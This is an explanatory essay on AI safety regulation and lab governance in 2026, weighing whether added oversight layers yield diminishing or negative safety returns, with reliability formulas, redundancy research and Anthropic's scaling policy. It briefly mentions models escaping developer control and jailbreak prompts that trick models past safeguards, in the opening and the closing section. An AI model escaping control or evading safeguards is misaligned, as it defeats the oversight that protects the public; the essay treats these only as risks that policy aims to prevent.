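# Diminishing returns and accumulating overhead in AI safety regulation and lab governance

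## AI oversight in 2026 and the claim that more of it can reduce safety

AI oversight is the checking of companies that build AI systems by governments, outside specialists or the companies' own staff. Oversight of catastrophic harm applies mostly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. The dangers it covers are AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that run with little human involvement, and models that escape their developers' control. Most of the rules are very new. As of December 2026, a large American developer is subject to a California statute, the European Union's AI Act and the promises in its own published safety framework. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect within weeks.

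As requirements accumulate, they may stop improving safety, or even reduce it. The people who write compliance reports are often the people who could be testing models. A regulator who receives a thousand filings may miss the alarming one. A slow approval can delay a security fix as easily as a dangerous product. People in nuclear power, banking and drug development have argued over the same problems for decades.

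An *oversight layer* is a separate requirement or body that checks an AI developer, such as an audit, an evaluation, a reporting duty or a review board. *Overhead* is the staff time, money, attention and delay that a layer uses. The *marginal safety return* of a layer is the change in risk from adding it to the layers already in place. If R(n) is the expected harm with n layers, the return on the next one is R(n) − R(n+1), which is positive when the new layer improves safety. The return includes indirect effects, such as the added risk when an engineer leaves testing to fill in forms. It also depends on the existing layers, so the same audit may reduce risk a lot at a company that nobody else checks and very little at one that already has five auditors.

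### Audits, evaluations, reporting duties and review boards

An evaluation tests whether a model can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen, and whether its safeguards hold against someone determined to get around them. The aim is to catch dangerous capabilities before the public has access to them.

An audit examines the company by comparing what it does with what its framework or the law requires. A company with a weak framework could follow it exactly, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

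Reporting duties require a company to disclose information through a transparency report at launch, an incident report when something goes wrong, and a periodic summary of risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, defends incident reporting on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome, so somebody has to watch what happens after release. It also favors whistleblower protections and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators because these bring out facts a company would not disclose by itself.

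A review board is a group with the authority to approve, delay or stop a decision such as a release. It exists to catch bad judgment, especially under commercial pressure, when the facts may already be known. AI law regulates this kind of oversight only lightly. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the company chooses the form of that review and who takes part.

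### What one developer faces in December 2026

Most of the table comes from three sources. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws term by term, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the agencies in charge of them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation organization METR, compares California's rules with Europe's.

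| Layer | Coverage | In force | Core duties | Recipient and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 training operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical incidents; send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; up to $1 million per violation |
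| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027 | Close to California's, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement every two years | Department of Financial Services; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Close to New York's, with yearly registration and a yearly outside audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
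| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Models above 10^25 operations, or smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model. The Code adds outside evaluators | European AI Office |
| US pre-release testing | Classified threshold | Order of June 2026 | Give the government early access to the model | Voluntary |
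| The developer's own safety framework | Whatever the company chooses | From adoption | Whatever the company has promised | Binding on large developers through SB 53 |

Only the California and European statutes are binding so far. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the draft imposed "broad compliance obligations" that were not specific enough. The legislature then amended the act to match California's law. The Illinois audit, the first that any US state has mandated, is more than a year away.

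Suppose a company above all these thresholds releases a new model in the US and Europe in mid-December. Under the Code of Practice, it should already have brought in independent evaluators, for whom the Code recommends at least twenty business days of access. It can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or if it cannot find qualified experts. It may also have offered the model to the federal government. On release day, California requires it to publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Under the statute, it can include all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. After release, it monitors for incidents, which it reports to California and the EU under different definitions and deadlines, and continues the quarterly summaries. In January, it must start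 reporting to two more states.

The number of companies in this position is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), relied on outside estimates from May 2026 that put three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as subject to the rules as well. The difference probably comes from the estimates, because developers seldom publish their computing totals and California's definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also counts computing for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The group is small either way, though KPMG expects it could grow quickly before 2030.

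Federal oversight is the hardest layer to describe because the government has kept most of it secret. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities and a voluntary scheme around it. Developers may give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Next Web reported that the White House finished the framework in August and that the benchmarks and coverage threshold are classified. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

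Voluntary layers of oversight can become mandatory in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned in June that the review windows and partner tiers could turn into "de facto compliance expectations", and by October Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) called the scheme a de facto licensing system. Conner also asks whether the scheme stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, one layer of oversight would be disabling another, which a count of layers would not show.

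The Commerce Department's testing center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has pre-release agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence. An evaluator's value as a separate check depends a good deal on its independence.

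### Which duties repeat and which differ

The CSIS study compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: the three now enacted, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that twenty AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a transparency proposal by Anthropic.

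All nine include four duties for developers: writing a safety framework, assessing their models' risks, taking steps to reduce those risks, and publishing the framework, often with redactions. Security measures are missing only from Anthropic's proposal, and whistleblower protection only from the Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act.

The frameworks differ in what they cover. SB 1047 would have bound computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and its Code adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks. The state laws define catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the EU classes an incident as serious if it causes even one death.

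The rules also differ on provisions that would let an outsider contradict the company. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required third-party review, but the requirement was removed before either was signed. Illinois kept it, and the EU Code kept it with exceptions. An earlier version of RAISE would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed too high a risk, but legislators cut that provision. None of the later bills CSIS examined revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS describes a trend toward "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations", and suspects that the final text of SB 53 locked in a pattern for later bills.

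The second and third state laws mostly require a document that a developer already has. Latham & Watkins expects that, apart from the audit, existing compliance programs will need "only modest adjustments" to meet Illinois's rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word "patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share definitions but differ in their agencies, deadlines and registration forms. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorses the near-identical laws as the base of a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A copied duty adds little work for the developer, but it also gives regulators little information that California did not already have. The new duties, outside audits and evaluations, are likely to add more overhead,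 but they are also the most likely to reveal something the company missed.

The number of AI rules is still growing. A federal bill from July includes its own framework requirement, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Even the EU's AI Omnibus, part of an effort to simplify the AI Act, added a ninth banned practice, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

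### Smaller returns, no return, negative return

People who say that AI companies face too many checks may mean different things, and evidence for a mild version of the claim is often used to support a strong one.

The mildest version of the claim is that each new layer of oversight reduces risk, but by less than the one before. When the layers look for the same faults, this follows almost from arithmetic. If a model has 80 flaws and each reviewer catches half of those that remain, the first finds 40, the second 20 and the third 10. Showing that real checks follow this pattern requires records of what each check found that the earlier ones had missed. Diminishing returns alone are no reason to stop adding layers, because finding ten more flaws may be well worth a third reviewer if the flaws are bad enough and the reviewer costs little enough.

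The stronger claim that a new layer of oversight adds nothing requires comparing similar companies with and without the layer, or the same companies before and after it, in a study large enough to detect a real effect. Catastrophes on the scale the state laws describe are rare, so a few quiet years with or without a new rule are almost no evidence of whether it works. Researchers have to use intermediate measures instead, such as serious flaws found before release. Even those can mislead, because an audit that finds no violations may have had no effect or may have deterred them.

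It is harder still to establish that a new layer of oversight makes things worse. The evidence must show that a safety outcome deteriorated and how the layer caused it, for example because testers moved to paperwork, a warning sat unread among routine reports, a fix waited for approval, or managers relaxed because someone else was checking. It must also rule out reverse causation. Legislators tend to add rules after accidents and to aim them at dangerous activities, so heavily regulated companies can look unsafe for reasons unrelated to the rules.

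AI policy already has its own argument that regulation can reduce safety. In his SB 1047 veto message, which CSIS quotes, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. His argument is plausible but isn't based on measurement, and the same is true of almost all claims so far that AI rules reduce safety.

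The claim that more oversight can reduce safety is separate from complaints about the burden of regulation. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" to speed up American innovation, but a rule can slow a company down and still make its models safer. Hours spent on paperwork measure overhead, and they are evidence about safety only if someone shows how those hours would otherwise have been used.

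### The case that there is too little

Many people who follow AI policy would say that oversight is still too limited to worry that more of it would reduce safety. The oldest of the state laws has been in force for eleven months, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules for four. These laws mostly require disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 puts into law what the major companies already claimed to do. If oversight has only a few thin layers, the next one should still add a good deal of safety.

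Some evidence supports this. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 34 percent. Both groups are outside graders with demanding standards, but excessive testing is unlikely to be the problem at a company that has not run these tests. CSIS also points to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. No authority could have required Anthropic to withhold it, and another company might have released it.

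*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a "critical first step". It describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later rules can draw on, so some of its benefit would come years later, and only if somebody reads the filings. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

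Concerns about too much AI oversight and too little can both be valid. Three states and the EU can all require a safety framework while nobody independent tests whether it works, which leaves the developer with redundant paperwork and too few checks. CSIS's comparison suggests a similar pattern, in which legislators most readily copied the duties a company can meet by writing documents and repeatedly dropped those that would have allowed outside inspection.

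Nobody yet has enough years of data to compare AI developers with and without a given layer of oversight and determine how far this claim holds. The first Illinois audits will not start before 2028. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors, drug agencies and workplace inspectors have decades of records, including some on rules that governments later repealed, though reactors and banks are only partly comparable to AI companies.

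## What one more check adds, and what it takes away

Suppose several checks stand between a finished AI model and its release, and each one misses a share q of the dangerous flaws it looks for. If the checks are independent, a flaw that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so n checks together miss qⁿ of the flaws. If q is 0.3, one check misses 30 percent, two miss 9 percent and five miss about a quarter of 1 percent. Each added check catches far fewer additional flaws than the one before, but it never increases the share missed.

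Real checks are seldom that independent. If every evaluator uses the same test questions, they will all miss a dangerous ability that those questions don't cover. This is a *common-cause failure*, a single weakness that defeats several checks at once. Let c be the share of flaws that every check misses. The share that escapes n checks is then c + (1 − c)qⁿ, so adding checks can't bring it below c.

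Checks also have overhead, and if it comes out of the time for improving safeguards, a check can make flaws more common even as it catches some of them. Let h be the chance that a model comes out of development with a dangerous flaw when nobody spends time on checks, and suppose each check raises that chance by a fraction a. The chance that a company releases a model with a dangerous flaw is then

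R(n) = h(1 + an)[c + (1 − c)qⁿ]

The table uses h = 0.10 and q = 0.3 throughout. These values and those for a and c are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the four for an AI developer.

| Checks | Risk with no overhead (a = 0, c = 0.05) | Risk with overhead (a = 0.08, c = 0.05) | Risk with overhead and more shared blind spots (a = 0.08, c = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
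| 1 | 3.35% | 3.62% | 4.75% |
| 2 | 1.36% | 1.57% | 3.16% |
| 3 | 0.76% | 0.94% | 2.75% |
| 4 | 0.58% | 0.76% | 2.73% |
| 5 | 0.52% | 0.73% | 2.83% |
| 6 | 0.51% | 0.75% | 2.97% |

In the middle case, a sixth check does more harm than good. Out of 100,000 releases, about 732 would carry a dangerous flaw past five checks. A sixth check would stop about 23 of those, but it would also take work away from prevention, which would let through about 41 new ones. When every check misses 20% of the flaws, the fifth check already does more harm than good.

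Risk turns upward only when there are flaws that no check can catch and the checks themselves make those flaws more common. With no overhead (a = 0), risk keeps falling toward 0.5 percent. It also keeps falling with the same overhead but no shared blind spots (c = 0), because each new check removes 70 percent of the remaining flaws while adding at most 8 percent to the supply.

The turn comes later when checks are weaker, because weak checks leave more flaws for later ones to find. If each check misses 60 percent of flaws instead of 30, the turn comes after the tenth check. Cutting the overhead to a quarter (a = 0.02) moves the turn only from the fifth check to the sixth.

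Having too many checks also adds much less risk than having too few. In the middle case, a company with ten checks has a risk of 0.90 percent, still slightly lower than with three. So even if the curve turns upward, there is reason to worry more about too few checks than too many, at least with numbers like these.

The benefit of an extra check also depends on what it looks for. If a sixth check has the same overhead as the others but catches a fifth of the flaws that the first five all miss, risk falls from 0.73 to 0.62 percent. Someone who only counted layers would see no difference between this check and a sixth copy of the old one.

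### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlapping layers in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with a flight that landed safely despite a rudder problem. The pilot explained afterward that other features of the aircraft had made up for it. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

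Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) explains that government reformers, by contrast, often wanted no duplication or overlap at all, and that Robert McNamara's budgeting system at the Pentagon followed this ideal. Landau objected that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that "the economy will be false and the control a ritual" when managers settle on one solution before they know what works.

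Nobody knows yet which AI evaluations catch the flaws that matter, so a government that kept only the best one would have to guess which it was. If the Commerce Department's testing center, whose independence came into doubt this year, were the only outside evaluator, nobody else could notice its mistakes.

The engineering behind the argument dates to 1956, when the mathematician John von Neumann was trying to build reliable computers from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. His solution, as Downer (2009) describes in *When Failure is an Option*, was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority answer. In theory, backups make failure far less likely. If a part and its independent backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail in that period is 1 in 100 million. Engineers could never demonstrate a rate that low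 by testing, so regulators came to rely on multiplying the probabilities instead.

Downer collects cases in which multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components gave the wrong answer. In June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down when its software generated a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which made the same calculation and shut down a few milliseconds later. On one Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed in flight because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the rings that prevent leaks.

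Engineers respond by making the backups different. According to Downer, experiments show that varied designs are safer than identical ones, though less safe than independent ones would be. Designers with similar training who receive the same specification tend to produce similar designs. AI evaluation is a small field, and its specialists may well share assumptions in the same way, so two separate evaluators could still have a large c. An evaluator who uses a different kind of evidence, such as incidents after release instead of test scores, is more likely to reduce c.

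An extra component can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. Four engines almost never all fail, but they double the number of engines that could explode. Boeing has argued, with far smaller probabilities, that its 777 is safer with two engines for this reason.

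### Sagan's guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this kind of reasoning to people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure through what he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

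Each additional guard raises the risk of common-mode error, because any guard could be working for the attackers and a single insider may defeat everybody else's efforts. Shirking means that guards pay less attention when they know that others are watching too. Overcompensation happens when people who feel well protected take bigger risks. For example, a company might release models faster because it is sure that outside evaluators would catch any problem.

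All three effects fit into the formula. Common-mode error raises c, and each new layer may raise it further. Shirking makes q grow with n, so each check becomes weaker as more are added. Overcompensation makes flaws more common, which has the same effect as a positive a, even if the checks take up nobody's time.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, shows how much depends on the assumed strength of these effects. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards stop it 84 percent of the time, five stop it only 56 percent of the time, and six never stop it.

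Bunn changes one assumption, so that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible than subtraction, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think that a sixth guard makes the rest worthless.

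A larger guard force can also improve security. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn suggests that a larger force might stand and fight. It can also have two people present for every critical task, which makes an insider less dangerous. But expanding quickly brings problems that Sagan didn't mention, such as tired guards on longer shifts and weaker background checks. Interviews suggested that both were happening at some plants after 2001. AI companies and regulators could face similar problems if they have to find many qualified evaluators quickly.

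Later work supports part of Sagan's account. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system. Common-mode error made the system backfire and shirking made matters worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause this. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal paper, proves that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable, although the loss may be small if a slight relaxation saves each member a lot of effort. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues instead that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis* overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

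None of these works identifies the point at which another check starts to make a real organization less safe. Bunn points out that no public data existed on how strong Sagan's effects were at any size of guard force, and that their strength couldn't be worked out from first principles. He proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. AI companies could do something similar by planting known flaws in a test model and counting how many each reviewer finds, first alone and then when other reviewers are also checking the model.

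Landau and Sagan both accept that independent checks improve reliability. They differ over how people behave once they know they are one layer among several. Landau worries about an organization that can't see its own mistake, and that risk is greatest when there are few checks. Sagan's mechanisms matter more when there are many checks, so both arguments can hold for the same company at different times.

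### Why overhead might reduce safety

In the formula, *a* is above zero only if checks draw effort away from preventing flaws. They may not, since a company could hire more people to deal with auditors and leave its engineers alone. The best-known theory of why effort shifts is in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a paper on how employers should pay people with several tasks.

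Holmstrom and Milgrom use the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores as an example, and show when opponents of such pay are right. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and teach the narrow skills that were tested.

Another example is a contractor who renovates a house and divides attention between care, t₁, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, t₂, which the homeowner can measure. The contractor receives a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for measured performance. The contractor finds effort equally burdensome on either task and is happy to do a certain amount of work for the fixed sum alone.

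With no bonus, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will divide the work as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on punctuality earns more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor moves all the effort to punctuality. If a job done without care is worthless to the owner, the best contract has no bonus, however accurately the owner can measure the finishing date.

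AI oversight has some of the same structure. A regulator can easily see whether a company published its framework on time, and fine one that didn't. It is harder for the regulator to tell whether an engineer spent an afternoon investigating a strange test result that might have meant nothing. A penalty for missing paperwork works much like a bonus for completing it, so the theory predicts that attention will move from the test result to the paperwork. Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework suggests that this can happen in practice.

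The result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where doing more of one makes the other easier, which makes rewarding the measured task more attractive. Writing a risk assessment could work this way if it makes engineers look for failures they would otherwise have ignored. Then a would be negative, and each check would reduce flaws before anyone had inspected anything. The sign of a probably varies between duties, and it is most likely to be positive for a form that nobody learns from.

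The theory also suggests a remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. For an AI company, this means having a compliance team handle filings so that researchers don't have to. The separation can't be complete, because the compliance team still has to ask the researchers what they found.

The paper's real-world evidence comes from pay contracts. Electronics companies, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This is decent evidence that measurement shapes incentives, but it doesn't show how much safety work a reporting duty displaces.

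### Safety clutter

Workplace safety researchers have studied the displacement more directly. In 2018, Andrew Rae and colleagues introduced the term *safety clutter* for procedures, documents and roles that organizations maintain in the name of safety but that don't make work safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish activities meant to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are largely a performance, though they may also help prevent injuries.

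Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of construction, summarize the three sources of clutter that Rae and colleagues identified:

- Duplication: several activities serve the same function and the extra ones add nothing. The near-identical framework duties in the three state AI laws may become an example.
- Generalization: a rule spreads beyond the setting that it suits, as when office staff have to follow protocols written for high-risk field work. An AI company would do this if it put a minor update through the full process for a new frontier model.
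- Over-specification: a simple practice acquires so much detail that it turns into a bureaucratic burden.

Rae and colleagues also noticed that organizations find it easier to add safety tasks than to remove them. Accidents and outside pressure regularly prompt new tasks, but organizations rarely have occasion to review the old ones.

In their 2026 study, Raheemy and colleagues tried to describe clutter in enough detail that a manager could recognize it. They held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following 26 supervisors, crew leaders and safety staff through full shifts. The researcher asked what each safety task was for and how long it took, but avoided asking directly about clutter because workers in the pilot had found the idea hard to discuss in the abstract.

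An electrician said, "I do a lot of paper rather than focusing on my actual work". A supervisor described one crew that heard about the dangers of heat in three meetings on the same day, for the same task. A superintendent said managers "just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not". Several people said the paperwork kept them away from the site, where they could have watched the work and talked to the crew about hazards.

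Raheemy and colleagues concluded that clutter usually comes from how people carry out an activity, and seldom from the activity itself. A lead welder made the same point about the safety tasks: "It is not that I am saying they are useless". A near-miss reporting system can be valuable overall and still require people to enter the same information twice. They call this conditional clutter, because a better design could remove the waste. Redesign can't fix pure clutter, where the activity relies on a false assumption or no longer serves its purpose. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a report from Australia's professional body for workplace safety, gives the example of companies that use their overall injury rate to judge the risk of serious injuries, which the evidence doesn't support.

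The headline of that report goes beyond the study's findings. Interviews and site visits can show that people spend time on tasks they consider useless, and sometimes that the tasks repeat each other, but not that the tasks raise the accident rate or that removing them would lower it. Raheemy and colleagues did not compare accident figures between cluttered and uncluttered sites, and they say that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries still needs more evidence.

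Workers can also be wrong about what protects them. A check that prevents one death in ten years will look pointless almost every time someone performs it. An engineer at an AI company may likewise see no point in a test for bioweapons knowledge that has never found anything. The engineer's complaint is good evidence that the test adds overhead, but weaker evidence that it does nothing.

Across the North American construction industry, rates of serious injury and death have stayed roughly flat despite decades of investment in safety systems. Clutter could explain that, but so could more dangerous projects or controls that were never strong enough. Field experiments on inspection come closer to showing whether a check changes the number of accidents.

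This research makes it plausible that *a* is positive for AI oversight, but it doesn't show how large *a* is. It also gives a reason not to remove whole layers of oversight. If most clutter lies in how people carry out a useful activity, abolishing the activity would remove its protection as well as the waste.

### A weak standard on the wrong company

A safety rule can backfire by changing the behavior of a company it doesn't cover, as well as one it does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* with a game between two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

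In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The generalist raises it from zero to β₀, at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². The finished product earns revenue equal to β₁, so customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies split the revenue. Before any of this happens, a regulator may set a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

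Suppose the generalist and the specialist split the revenue equally and there is no regulation. The generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the product's existing level of 0.50. The generalist can then do nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist do all the work. The specialist earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401, which leaves barely enough profit to stay in business. The generalist earns 0.245 and spends nothing, so it is better off than before. The product's safety falls to 0.49.

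Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split as well. The generalist then gets about 88 percent of the revenue and does half of the safety work, and the product again comes out at 0.49.

A drop of 0.01 is small, but a lower standard can reduce safety more. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the generalist stop contributing, so the product only just meets the standard. A minimum slightly above 0.375 therefore cuts safety by about a quarter from 0.50. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by ignoring the rule, and safety returns to 0.50. A strict standard works as intended. If the specialist has to reach 0.60, the product reaches 0.60.

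Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both companies get some of the revenue, some minimum safety standard just below the unregulated level lowers safety if it applies only to the specialist. They also found this effect when they solved tens of thousands of games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety. The range of harmful standards is wider when the generalist takes a larger share of the revenue.

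Setting standards for both companies can work much better. If the generalist has to reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have preferred this outcome without regulation, but they couldn't trust each other to deliver it because the specialist would gain by cutting back at the last step. A legal requirement makes the commitment credible. In this case, adding a second layer undoes the harm that regulating only the specialist could cause, contrary to what a simple rule against adding layers would imply.

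The game assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and always enforces the standard, and that either company can supply the same kind of safety. In practice, a hospital software company may be unable to remove a dangerous ability that the original developer left in the model. The game also leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which would give a developer reasons to keep investing. Because of these simplifications, its numbers, like those in the layering formula, are not forecasts.

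It doesn't suggest that the present state laws backfire, either. The California and New York laws apply to developers of the largest models, the generalists in this game, and mostly require disclosure rather than a minimum level of safety. The harmful arrangement is a lenient standard for businesses that use AI and none for the companies that build it. The United States would move closer to that if Congress removed the state duties on developers and left only modest rules for AI in hospitals and banks, even though there would be fewer layers of regulation.

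## AI companies' own safety frameworks and evaluations

A safety framework is a company's published plan for finding out whether its models have become dangerous and for protecting people if they have. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that the rules in California, New York and the EU build on them. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and explained most of the changes, so the policy is a good record of how a framework affects the company that writes it.

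### From threshold to sign-off

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would put matching protections in place before going further. Anthropic has taken this approach furthest for the risk of biological weapons.

Anthropic first defines a *capability threshold*. A model reaches the biology threshold, roughly, when it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Staff then evaluate new models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, or if they can no longer rule that out, Anthropic applies safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. They also include rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls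 against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, staff experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

The expensive requirements in this design take effect only when a company concludes that its model has reached the threshold. Until then, the company doesn't have to add any safeguards, however careful the rest of the process is.

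### What the old policy achieved and what it displaced

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3 of its policy. When that version came out in February 2026, he described the old policy's effects inside the company.

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's safety policy with producing classifiers that defend against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required them. Much of the remaining work was dull coordination. Teams with other priorities had to build the classifiers into the live product, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose innocent questions were blocked, and get the partners who host Anthropic's models to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes this work wouldn't have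 happened without a public goal backed by leadership, but he isn't sure it deserved so much of the company's energy.

Documenting its safeguards also helped Anthropic. It produced a long report to show that it met the ASL-3 standard, and Karnofsky found that gathering the material exposed the safeguards' weakest points. Afterward, people who wanted to loosen a safeguard had to consider how they would explain the change in the next update. This is the favorable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, where the paperwork makes the real work easier.

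Security went less well. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, mainly limits on how fast data can leave its network, which would slow a thief copying a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks that was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected the many small, unglamorous fixes that make an organization harder to break into. This is also roughly what the theory predicts, because a named control aimed at a published standard is easier to demonstrate than general good practice. Karnofsky gives no figures for staff time or break-ins, and the size of the effect is unknown.

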